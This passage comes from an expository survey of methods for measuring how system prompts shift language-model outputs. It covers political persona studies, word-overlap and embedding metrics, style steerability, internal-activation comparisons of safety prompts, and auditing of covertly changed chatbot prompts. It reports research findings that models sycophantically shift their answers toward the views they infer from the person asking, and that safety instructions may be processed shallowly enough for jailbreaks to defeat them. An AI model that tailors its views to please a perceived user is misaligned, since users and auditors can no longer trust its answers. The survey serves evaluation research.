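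The model's share uses each model's average in place of $\bar s_c$. On the economic axis, the instruction accounted for 88.2% of the variance and model identity for 2.5%. On the society axis, the shares were 93.1% and 0.7%. The interaction between instruction and model accounted for another 8.4% on the economic axis and 5.1% on the society axis, which means that the same instruction moved some models further than others. The remaining 1% or so on each axis was run-to-run variation.

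The instruction's share of the variance in scores depends heavily on which instructions the researchers choose. Suppose two models always score 10 points apart, and one persona raises each model's score 40 points above that model's average while an opposite persona lowers it by 40. The persona then accounts for a variance of $40^2 = 1{,}600$ and the model for $5^2 = 25$, so the persona's share is 98%. If the researchers replace the personas with two wordings that move each model up or down by only one point, the model's share becomes $25/26$, or 96%, even though the models are still 10 points apart.

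Bućan and colleagues concede that their high figures partly result from the study's design, because they wrote the personas to span the political range. They regard the small model share as a real finding because a model that refused to move would have raised it, but such a model does not always raise it. If one model scores 90 and 10 under opposite personas and another scores 50 under both, both average 50 and the model share is zero, even though the second model ignores its instructions. The difference in how the two models respond appears in the interaction between model and persona, which makes up half the variance in this example. The study's small interaction shares are therefore better evidence than its small model share that all seven models followed the personas.

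In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) reported a seemingly opposite result. Seven models, given no personas, completed three political questionnaires ten times each, with a different lead-in before the statements each time, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". On the five axes in the main results, model identity explained 90% to 98% of the variance and the lead-in less than 2%. On the authority axis of one questionnaire, SapplyValues, model identity explained only 73%, but the lead-in still explained only 1%.

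The two studies are compatible, as the example with two models shows. Bućan and colleagues give the same explanation, though they describe the other study as varying the questionnaire's wording. In fact, that study changed only the lead-in and kept the statements the same. The lead-ins may have had no effect. The economic score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale from −10 to 10, had a standard deviation of 0.23 across the ten lead-ins, but 0.72 across ten runs with an identical prompt.

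Other changes in wording matter more. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, by Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, found that prompt phrasing can significantly change a model's scores, while sampling settings such as temperature have little effect. The figure of under 2% therefore applies to ten nearly synonymous sentences, not to wording in general.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) varied both the persona and the form of the question, so the two effects can be compared directly. For each persona, they gave eight open models the 62-statement Political Compass Test under 300 combinations of language, phrasing, answer format and other features. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, 6.94 with a free-market persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. Changing the language, one of the strongest of the other influences,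 had a much smaller effect, often moving the models by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

### Displacement and proximity

Measuring displacement and measuring proximity can lead to opposite conclusions about which direction a model is easier to push in. Suppose a model scores 70 without a persona on an economic axis where 100 is the most left-wing position and 0 the most right-wing. It moves to 92 when the tester asks for the most left-wing position and to 12 when the tester asks for the most right-wing one. The displacement is 22 to the left and 58 to the right, so the model seems much easier to push to the right. However, it ends 8 points from the left-wing target and 12 from the right-wing one, so by proximity it followed the left-wing instruction better. The model also used more of the available room when pushed right (83%) than when pushed left (73%).

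The contradiction comes from the starting point. For a model that starts at $b$ and does not overshoot, displacement $d$ and proximity $p$ add up to the distance between start and target, which is $100 - b$ on the left and $b$ on the right. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

$$d_R - d_L = (2b - 100) + (p_L - p_R)$$

The first term depends only on the starting point and is zero at $b = 50$. The model then always ends closer to its target in the direction with the larger displacement. In the example, the starting point alone would make the rightward displacement 40 points larger than the leftward one. The model ends farther from its target on the right than on the left, which reduces the difference by 4 points to the observed 36.

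The table gives the study's averages over the seven models for the strongest persona in each direction. A lower proximity value is better.

| Persona | Displacement | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

As in the example, the right-wing persona moved the models further on the economic axis, but the left-wing one brought them closer to its target. All seven models started on the progressive side of the society axis, and all except Grok 4.3 also started on the economic left. Bućan and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry comes from these starting positions and does not show that models follow right-wing instructions more readily.

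The social personas fit this explanation less well, because the authoritarian persona moved the models further and also brought them closer to its target. This may be partly because the table measures proximity on the society axis, from progress to tradition, while the libertarian and authoritarian personas are mainly about liberty and authority, which the quiz scores on the government axis.

On the government axis, the models' average score started at about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered it by 49.9 points, to about 6, and the libertarian persona raised it by 29.3, to about 85. These shifts differ by 20.6 points, and by the formula above, the off-centre start accounts for only 12 of them. The other 9 or so arise because the models ended about 6 points from full authority but about 15 from full liberty. The authoritarian persona was therefore more effective on this axis, although its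 text may simply have been more extreme. None of the personas includes a target score, and the researchers chose the ends of the scale as targets.

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the Political Compass Test with 200,000 synthetic personas, then added explicit political cues to the persona descriptions. Right-authoritarian cues moved every model in the intended direction. Left-libertarian cues moved all the models with 70 billion or more parameters as intended, but moved three of the four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to the economic right. A model that starts on the left has little room to move further left, but that doesn't explain why these smaller models moved right.

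### When a stronger instruction has less effect

A more extreme persona usually moved the models further. On the economic axis, however, five of the seven models were less left-wing under the most radical left-wing persona than under the one a step below it. When distance included the society axis, only Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok moved less under the most radical persona. Kimi and Qwen became less left-wing on the economic axis but moved further on the society axis, so their total distance increased.

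Bućan and colleagues call this saturation and suggest several causes. Safety training might keep models from taking extreme positions, or the models might have reached the limit of what they learned about left-wing views. They argue that the pattern is evidence against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view a prompt expresses, because a purely sycophantic model should become more extreme as the instruction does. They also rule out a retreat into neutral answers, because models chose "neutral" for only 1.92% of statements under the radical left-wing persona, compared with 37.93% without a persona.

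A simpler explanation is that more radical left-wing views do not always score further left on the questionnaire. A revolutionary who wants to abolish private companies may reject a proposal to regulate them better, so a model that played this persona faithfully could score further to the right. Bućan and colleagues leave this possibility open and do not treat the counts as proof that any individual model reversed. A tester could check by looking at which answers changed and judging whether a real revolutionary would have given the same ones.

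### Movement on axes the instruction did not name

Certain political positions commonly go together, and the models tended to adopt them together. Left-wing personas also moved the models towards progress, and right-wing personas moved them towards tradition. In two smaller follow-up experiments, Bućan and colleagues specified positions on two axes at once. The first used four personas that combined positions on the economic and government axes, such as an authoritarian left-winger. The second did the same for the economic and society axes. Each model completed the questionnaire five times per persona.

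The four personas in the first experiment contained nothing about tradition or progress, yet each model's society score varied by between 31.7 and 62.1 points across them. Scores on the economic axis, which the personas did cover, varied by between 50.3 and 83.2 points. Every model scored on the traditional side, between 20.4 and 39.0, under the authoritarian right-wing persona, and above 60 under the other three. An operator who asked only for free markets and strong government would also have received conservative answers about culture.

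Bućan and colleagues measured the range of combinations a model can reach by joining its four average positions into a quadrilateral and calculating the quadrilateral's area as a share of the whole square. The table compares this coverage with dispersion in the main study.

| Model | Dispersion | Coverage, economic and government | Coverage, economic and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.32 | 30.9% | 25.7% |
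| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.28 | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 31.41 | 33.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.17 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.75 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.49 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 24.04 | 14.5% | 10.6% |

Claude and Grok have almost the same dispersion, but Grok's coverage is more than twice as large. The average distance a model moves is therefore a poor measure of the variety of positions it can take. Bućan and colleagues write that the three models with low coverage stayed close to where they had started. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since every model had an economic range of at least 50 points. A quadrilateral can also have a small area because it is long and thin, which would happen if a model moved freely between two familiar packages of political views but seldom left the line between them.

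In the second experiment, all seven models came closer to the corners for left-wing progressives and right-wing traditionalists than to the corners for left-wing traditionalists and right-wing progressives. The average difference ranged from 5.8 to 12.9 points across the models. The questionnaire could explain some of this, because many of its statements count towards more than one axis. A single answer to such a statement changes a model's score on two axes at once, so some combinations of scores are impossible whatever the model answers.

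Debevc and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Political Compass Test, on which no statement counts towards both axes. They gave models an authoritarian left-wing persona and counted how many answers went in the requested direction, with 50% expected by chance. The average was 74% on economic statements but only 48% on social ones, excluding the smallest model, which did no better than chance under any persona. The models hardly ever refused. In one case, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, which is reasonable for a left-winger but counts as a libertarian answer. The low social score may reflect what the test counts as authoritarian as much as any limit of the models.

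### Controls for length, temperature and refusal

The strongest personas were slightly longer than the moderate ones, and all were much more specific than an ordinary system prompt. Bućan and colleagues tested whether length alone could move the answers with a placebo, a 228-word persona called "The Reflective Inquirer" that had no political content. It moved DeepSeek's answers by 3.94 points, compared with an average of 37.78 for the four strongest political personas. Some of the 3.94 points must be run-to-run variation.

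The second control lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 under the strongest authoritarian persona. DeepSeek's displacement fell from 45.8 to 41.2, and the shift kept its direction on all four axes. Two runs at the lower temperature are too few to show whether temperature affects the size of the shift, but the result makes random sampling an unlikely cause of the shift.

The third control tested whether the main study's answer format had hidden refusals, since a model that must choose a label cannot decline. When the system prompt explicitly allowed refusal, DeepSeek refused 5 of 420 statements (1.19%) under three of the strongest personas. Eight of the nine shifts that the team compared kept their direction, and the exception was a small economic shift under the libertarian persona. The model still could not give a qualified answer, and Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that forcing it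 to choose a label may exaggerate the shifts.

All three controls ran on DeepSeek only. It had the lowest dispersion of the seven models, so the others might react more strongly to both neutral and political texts. But the gap between 3.94 and 37.78 is large enough that length probably doesn't explain the main result for any of them. The refusal check is harder to generalise, because companies train their models to refuse different things. In the first follow-up experiment, for example, Claude refused three statements when given no persona, while the other models answered every statement.

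A single placebo also cannot show which part of a political persona changes the model's answers. Debevc and colleagues compared short labels with longer descriptions of the same ideology, and the longer descriptions moved the larger models further towards the economic extremes. Extra length therefore seems to matter when it adds relevant content, even if length alone does not. Models below 8 billion parameters responded about equally to both.

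### Flexibility or compliance

A model whose answers change a lot with its political instructions can serve users across the political spectrum, for example by arguing a conservative's case as well as a socialist's, without imposing its developer's views on either. Researchers call this aim steerable pluralism. But large changes could also mean that the model has learned to adopt any view it detects in a prompt, in which case whoever controls the system prompt also controls the politics of its answers.

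Consistency between models fits the first reading quite well. Bućan and colleagues calculated how far each persona moved each of the 70 answers, then compared every pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the shifts rank in the same order in both models. For the strongest authoritarian persona, the average correlation was 0.79, and all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the statements. For the moderate version, the average was only 0.46. The models seem to have encoded a similar, detailed picture of what an authoritarian believes and applied it to each statement. They may have learned it from similar training data, and similar starting answers would also make their shifts more alike.

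*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) supports the second reading. The researchers asked six frontier models the same questions and varied only what the prompt revealed about the person asking. All six leaned left on three questionnaires under the default prompt, but their answers shifted considerably when the prompt described the person as a conservative Republican, even though it didn't tell them to adopt conservative views. Some of the shifts in other studies may likewise occur because models tend to agree with whoever appears to have written the prompt.

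The main experiment cannot show whether the models are flexible or sycophantic, because its personas specified which views to express. Answering in character was the correct response, and either kind of model would have done so. Saturation does not distinguish them either, since the questionnaire could have caused it. A more informative test would combine an operator's persona with a user who holds the opposite views. A model that keeps to the persona is following its instructions, while a shift towards the user's views is probably sycophancy.

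When a model's answers move little, the reason is just as unclear. The model may have a deliberate policy of political consistency, be too cautious to engage, or have content filters on particular topics, which Bućan and colleagues mention as a possibility for DeepSeek. It may also be unable to do the task. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, stayed near the centre under every persona. Only half of its answers pointed in the requested direction, as they would if it had answered at random, so its position may reflect inability rather than steady moderation.

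A model's questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to how it performs other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and a model's own position on the questionnaires did not significantly predict its errors. With only 26 models, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. Debevc and colleagues tested personas directly and found that they changed hate-speech judgements, but only modestly compared with the effects of model size and of which group the text targeted. A persona that moves a model across most of the political scale may therefore have much less effect on how the model moderates comments, though it could still greatly affect the model's answers when users ask for its opinion.

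Bućan and colleagues think a limit on the political positions a model can adopt is more serious than a biased default. An operator can correct the default with a few sentences in the system prompt, and can also change it without telling users. But if a model could not combine support for redistribution with traditional family values under any system prompt, a religious charity that wanted an assistant with both views would need a differently trained model.

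## Changes of wording and style, and changes inside the model

Some alignment instructions change only how a model writes and leave its decisions and opinions the same. For example, an operator may want short answers, a formal tone or plain language. Refusal labels and positions on a political scale don't measure these changes, but a tester can compare the words, meaning or style of the answers. With an open model, the tester can also compare the numbers the model computes while it reads the request.

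### Word overlap

ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share. Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed it for scoring automatic summaries against summaries written by people. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the balanced version of the score is

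$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. Lin's general formula can give more weight to the share of the reference summary that the other text covers. The balanced version is better suited to comparing answers given under two different instructions, because neither answer is a reference.

The score is a poor guide to whether two answers do the same thing. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" have five words each and share four of them in order, so they score $8/10 = 0.80$. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this is not something I can assist with" share only "I" and "with", so they score $4/14 = 0.29$, although both are refusals. The scores also depend on how the software splits words, and rise to 0.91 and 0.40 if it splits "can't" at the apostrophe.

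ROUGE-L can therefore show that the wording changed, but testers need refusal labels to tell whether the model still refuses. Like the other distances, ROUGE-L also needs a baseline for run-to-run variation.

### Embeddings and negation

Embeddings usually place two differently worded refusals close together, but they can also place a statement close to its opposite. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Cosine similarity to the original was 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. Eight models placed the negation closer, and the ninth gave a tie.

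Cao then used a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated almost equivalent, the embeddings placed the first sentence closer to the second than to its own negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated only roughly equivalent, the first sentence was closer to its negation in 52% of cases.

A single "not" may affect similarity even less in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about research grants that is more than forty words long. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. Similarity also varies between embedding models. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" had similarities between 0.56 and 0.97 across three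 models.

The problem is smaller for most refusals, because a refusal and a page of instructions differ in far more than one word. It is serious when an instruction reverses the verdict of an otherwise similar answer, such as changing an investment from "suitable" to "unsuitable". Cao addresses this by giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases. This improved results on negation tasks, but Cao recommends keeping the original embeddings for other tasks.

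### Style as a set of measured features

An embedding distance also does not show what changed. A tester who wants to know whether answers became longer or more formal can measure those qualities directly. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, used four. Length is a word count. Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school year a reader needs:

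$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formality score is $(N - V + 100)/2$, where $N$ is the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, and $V$ is the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections. It is based on the idea that informal language depends more on its context, as "she did it again" does. Lexical diversity measures how many words a text typically runs before repetition pushes the share of different words below a threshold, usually 0.72.

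Simple formulas like these are easy to check, but they only approximate what readers notice. When Chang and colleagues used a small language model to judge which of two texts ranked higher on each quality, its judgments matched the formulas 84% of the time for length, 73% for formality and reading difficulty, and 67% for diversity. Some of the disagreement may come from the small model's errors.

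To combine the four features, the researchers rescaled each one so that 0 and 1 marked the ends of the middle 95% of their 8,303 source texts. Each text is then a point with four coordinates, and the distance between two points measures the change in style. A step of 0.1 represents about one school year of reading difficulty or about 143 words of length. A different collection of source texts would change this scaling, and therefore how much each feature counts towards the distance.

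### Moving the wrong amount and moving the wrong way

Chang and colleagues asked 16 models to rewrite texts, with requests such as "make this slightly more formal and much longer". Let $z_0$ be the position of the original text, $z^*$ the position the user wants and $\hat z$ the position of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the position the user wants, $\lVert z^* - \hat z\rVert$, which is proximity measured in several dimensions.

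The researchers split this error into two parts. Write $d = z^* - z_0$ for the requested movement, $v = \hat z - z_0$ for the actual one, and $v_\parallel$ and $v_\perp$ for the parts of $v$ along the requested direction and at right angles to it. Then

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert d - v_\parallel\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert v_\perp\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

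Miscalibration measures whether the model moved too far or too little in the requested direction. Orthogonality measures side effects as a share of the model's total movement. It is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movements, so at 0.71 the model has moved as far sideways as along the requested line.

Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and equally formal, and the rewrite is 0.3 harder to read and 0.4 more formal. The rewrite fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. The text moved a total distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$, and the unrequested change in formality was 0.4, so orthogonality is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.41$.

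In the main test, with 2,048 rewriting tasks, the median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for positions chosen at random. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. But orthogonality was at least 0.718 for every model when it wrote a single answer. More detailed prompts, including one with an instruction to change nothing else, did not solve this problem.

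Chang and colleagues conclude that side effects are the main obstacle, but their measure, orthogonality, also counts requested changes made in the wrong proportions. Each task in the main test asked for changes to three of the four features. If a user wants three equal changes and the model makes only one of them, exactly as asked and with no other change, orthogonality is 0.82. Some of the reported side effects may therefore be changes the user asked for. A tester can separate these from unrequested changes by reporting the change in each feature the instruction did not mention.

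Other results show real side effects more directly. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 when it had to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it had to move them in opposite directions. In one case, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was asked to make a social media post more formal but easier to read. It turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "an acquaintance from high school", and longer words throughout the post raised its reading difficulty by about seven school years.

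The researchers then trained this smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low steering error. They used a simpler test with two features, difficulty and formality, and requested a change to just one. The table gives averages over 1,024 tasks.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
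| Trained to reduce the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error made the model much better at moving by the right amount, but did not reduce side effects. Before training, the model copied the original text unchanged in 13% of tasks, and training stopped this. A copy has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1, so the low orthogonality before training is partly misleading.

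The formulas can also show apparent side effects that a reader would hardly recognise. After training, the model made one news text more informal with phrases such as "totally getting roasted". The text's average sentence length rose from 23 to 33 words, which raised its reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6 even though the words became shorter.

These were user requests to rewrite a given text, but the method also works for a system prompt. The tester takes $z_0$ from the answers without the instruction and $\hat z$ from the answers with it, and should average each over several runs. An instruction such as "be professional" gives no target, so the tester can't calculate a steering error. The tester can still report the change in each feature and find, for example, that a request for a professional tone also made the answers longer and harder to read.

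### Comparing a model's internal activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the layer updates and passes on. Two instructions may produce different activations for the same request, and comparing them can show where in the model the instruction has an effect. This comparison requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be done on most commercial models.

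In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) made this comparison for 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 20 system prompts, 100 general requests and a baseline without a system prompt. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which used it to compare layers of different neural networks.

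Let $X$ be a table of activations at one layer without an instruction, with one row for each token and one column for each number in the activation. Let $Y$ be the same table with the instruction. Both tables must cover the same tokens. When *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared two ways of prompting a model, it therefore used only the tokens of the question. The tester subtracts each column's average from that column and computes

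$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It compares the pattern of similarities among the tokens, so it stays at 1 if the instruction rotates all the activations together or multiplies them by the same number.

For example, suppose three tokens have one activation each, and without an instruction these are 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average leaves −1, 0 and 1. If an instruction changes the activations to 1, 3 and 2, subtracting the average leaves −1, 1 and 0, and CKA is $1^2/(2 \times 2) = 0.25$. If it instead raises every activation by 10, to 11, 12 and 13, subtracting the average leaves −1, 0 and 1 again, so CKA is 1, as it would be if the activations hadn't changed.

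### How many layers an instruction alters

Usama and Chang averaged CKA over the 100 requests at each of a model's $L$ layers and counted a layer as altered if the average was below 0.95. Penetration depth is the share of altered layers:

$$\mathrm{Pen}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\,\#\left\{\text{layers } j : \overline{\mathrm{CKA}}_j(s, s_0) < 0.95\right\}$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt and $s_0$ is the baseline. The table gives the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

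| Type of instruction | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor who answers in iambic pentameter | 50.3% |
| Format | Bullet points only | 44.5% |
| Subject area | A physics professor at MIT | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence, hacking or illegal activities | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal instructions was not statistically significant. The gap between persona and safety instructions remained in the larger models, at 81.5% against 9.1% for Llama 3.1 70B and 33.0% against 5.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and that this explains why jailbreaks can defeat them.

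The paper overstates how far its 0.95 threshold is from chance variation. When the researchers compared halves of the data under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They place the threshold about 300 standard deviations below this average, but $(0.997 - 0.95)/0.003$ is about 16. That is still a large gap, so the error does not undermine the finding that the altered layers really changed.

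More seriously, the threshold exaggerates differences between instructions. CKA cannot exceed 1, so it is flat near its maximum, and small changes in the activations hardly lower it. Usama and Chang prove that the drop grows with the square of the change. If a persona lowers CKA to 0.88 at some layer, an instruction with half the effect on the activations would lower it to roughly 0.97. Only the persona would count as altering the layer, so an instruction that moderately affected every layer could have a penetration depth of zero.

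The percentages also depend on the threshold of 0.95. The most affected of the 14 smaller models, OLMo-2-7B, had an overall penetration depth of 54.5% with a threshold of 0.90 and 81.8% with 0.99. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same, but this does not show how the gap between persona and safety instructions would change.

### Changes that CKA cannot detect

The three-token example suggests a more basic reason safety instructions might seem shallow. If an instruction moves the activations of all the request's tokens by the same amount in the same direction, subtracting the averages removes the change. Usama and Chang cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses. A safety instruction that moved every token equally along that direction could therefore affect refusals while leaving CKA at 1.

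Their second experiment fits this explanation. They subtracted each request's baseline activations from its activations under a system prompt, and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt's type, out of the five types of instruction, from the difference. The classifier was right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% by chance, and its accuracy exceeded 85% at every layer. Usama and Chang infer that the model encodes a safety instruction throughout but does not use it to restructure its computation. However, a uniform shift would also be easy to classify, and CKA would not detect it. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the 19 system prompts rather than the five types, unless the researchers tested it on prompts not used in training.

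Usama and Chang also compared three restrictive safety instructions with a permissive one, "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." They plotted CKA against layer number for each instruction. The curves for the restrictive and permissive instructions had an average correlation of 0.997, and they describe the instructions as "computationally indistinguishable".

The curves show only how much each layer changed from the baseline, not in what direction. Since the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change, two small opposite changes produce the same drop. One instruction could push a model towards refusal and the other equally far towards compliance, and their curves would match. Correlation also ignores scale, so the curves could match in shape even if one instruction had a larger effect. To show that the instructions are equivalent, a tester would have to directly compare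 the activations under the two instructions and check whether the model gives the same answers to harmful requests.

Research on other networks also shows that a CKA value needs support from a test of behaviour. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), moving the activations of a single example can reduce CKA from 1 to almost zero without affecting how well the network separates its classes. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. Conversely, *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) found small changes in a vision model's activations that severely changed its function.

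### Activation patching

Usama and Chang used activation patching for such a test, replacing part of a model's computation to see whether the output changes. They ran each model with a system prompt, then replaced the activations at selected layers with those from a run without one. If the instruction works through those layers, its effect on the answer should weaken or disappear.

The researchers patched the five layers with the lowest CKA (the most altered), then the five with the highest (the least altered), and measured how much each patch changed the share of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if the effect of patching the most altered layers was larger by more than 0.01. Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest models, patching the most altered layers changed the share by more than 0.42, while patching the least altered layers changed it by less than 0.03.

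The result is good evidence that the altered layers affect the format of an answer. It is weaker evidence that CKA generally finds the layers responsible for an instruction's effect, because all ten test requests were programming tasks such as reversing a string. The experiment did not measure refusals, so it cannot show which layers are responsible for a safety instruction's effect.

The experiment's design also partly explains the contrast. Where an instruction has hardly changed the activations, patching replaces them with nearly identical ones, so it can hardly change the answer. For safety instructions, a better experiment would use harmful requests that the model refuses only when given the instruction. The tester would patch one layer at a time and count how many refusals turned into answers. If patching layers with a high CKA turned refusals into answers, CKA would have failed to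 detect a change that affects whether the model refuses.

### Penetration depth and differences in wording

Usama and Chang also tested whether deeper internal changes go with larger changes in the answers. They measured divergence as 1 minus the average ROUGE-L between a model's answers under different system prompts. Across the 17 models, divergence had a rank correlation of 0.761 with penetration depth. For example, OLMo-2-7B had a penetration depth of 68.8% and a divergence of 0.683, while SmolLM2-1.7B had 4.2% and 0.493.

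The correlation compares models, so it does not show that persona instructions change behaviour more than safety instructions do. It also rests on fewer than 17 independent cases, because six of the models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. All six have low penetration depth, from 3.6% to 20.1%. If something about that family makes its answers more uniform, the correlation could arise without any general link between the two measures. The baseline may also be less neutral for models whose chat template fills an empty system slot.

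SmolLM2's divergence of 0.493 is high for a model in which hardly any layers crossed the threshold, so small internal changes can evidently lead to very different wording. Comparing answers under two minimal prompts, such as "You are an AI" and "Respond to the user", would show how much divergence to expect from an instruction with almost no content. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, so it would give little weight to the one change that a safety instruction is meant to cause.

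Some of the reported statistics do not match the described samples. With format prompts excluded, the correlation was 0.645 with a p-value of 0.032, which fits 11 models, not the 14 in the smaller group. The check on prompt length found a correlation of 0.400 between token count and penetration depth, with a p-value of 0.505. This fits five data points, presumably the averages for the five types of instruction, which are too few to rule out an effect of length. A direct comparison is more convincing, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts, averaging 15.0 tokens against 13.8.

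### The result depends on the requests

The 100 requests covered factual questions, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. A persona or format instruction applies to all of these. For example, a model told to be a Shakespearean actor must answer even a geography question in verse. An instruction to refuse help with hacking applies to almost none of them, so a large change in how the model processed ordinary questions would have been a side effect, not a sign of better safety. Usama and Chang mention that safety instructions concern only a narrow class of requests, but they still treat the low figure as a weakness of the instructions.

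Even if some of the requests had been harmful, averaging CKA over requests before applying the threshold could have hidden the effect. Suppose a safety instruction lowered CKA at some layer to 0.6 on 10 of the 100 requests and left it at 0.997 on the rest. The average would be 0.957, and the layer would count as unaltered.

Safety instructions can clearly change how a model responds to the requests they are meant for. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. This increase and the 7.3% both depend on the requests used, so neither measures a safety instruction's strength in general.

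The same holds for any average distance. If a share $h$ of the requests is harmful, and the instruction changes behaviour by $D_{\text{harmful}}$ on those and by $D_{\text{other}}$ on the others, the average is

$$D = h\,D_{\text{harmful}} + (1-h)\,D_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose an instruction raises the refusal rate by 17.7 percentage points on harmful requests and by 0.5 points on other requests. The average increase is 0.7 points if 1% of the requests are harmful and 9.1 points if half are. A tester can therefore make the instruction look weak or strong by choosing the share of harmful requests.

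An operator who wants to know how a new system prompt will affect users should test it on the mix of requests that users actually send. A tester comparing the effects of a persona and a safety instruction should instead report separate results for requests that each instruction covers, borderline requests and unrelated requests. Ideally, a safety instruction would change behaviour a lot on the first group and almost not at all on the last, but a test using only unrelated requests would make that instruction appear to have no effect.

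## Detecting a changed instruction in a deployed chatbot

In the tests so far, the tester chose the instructions, but journalists and researchers who audit a commercial chatbot from outside can rarely do so. The operator may rewrite the system prompt at any time without telling anyone, and auditors can work only from the chatbot's answers.

Reading a chatbot's answers is often not enough to detect a changed instruction. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) gives an example about abortion policy. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model listed points of agreement and points of dispute. When another prompt made it a member of a conservative Christian community and told it never to mention its faith, the model stressed adoption, support for families and the protection of unborn children. A user who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to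 suspect that the prompt had been changed.

### Comparing two batches of answers

Kröger and Barkett's method is one of the distribution tests explained earlier. Levin and colleagues designed it to show whether a service was using someone else's system prompt.

The auditor chooses a topic and has a language model write a few open questions about it. Kröger and Barkett used five per topic. One of their questions on religion was how the chatbot feels when a public figure quotes scripture in a speech. The auditor puts each of the $n$ questions to the chatbot $k$ times to obtain a baseline, and does the same again at a later date. If $y_{ji}$ is the $i$-th answer to question $j$ in the baseline and $y'_{ji}$ the corresponding answer in the later batch, the average embeddings are

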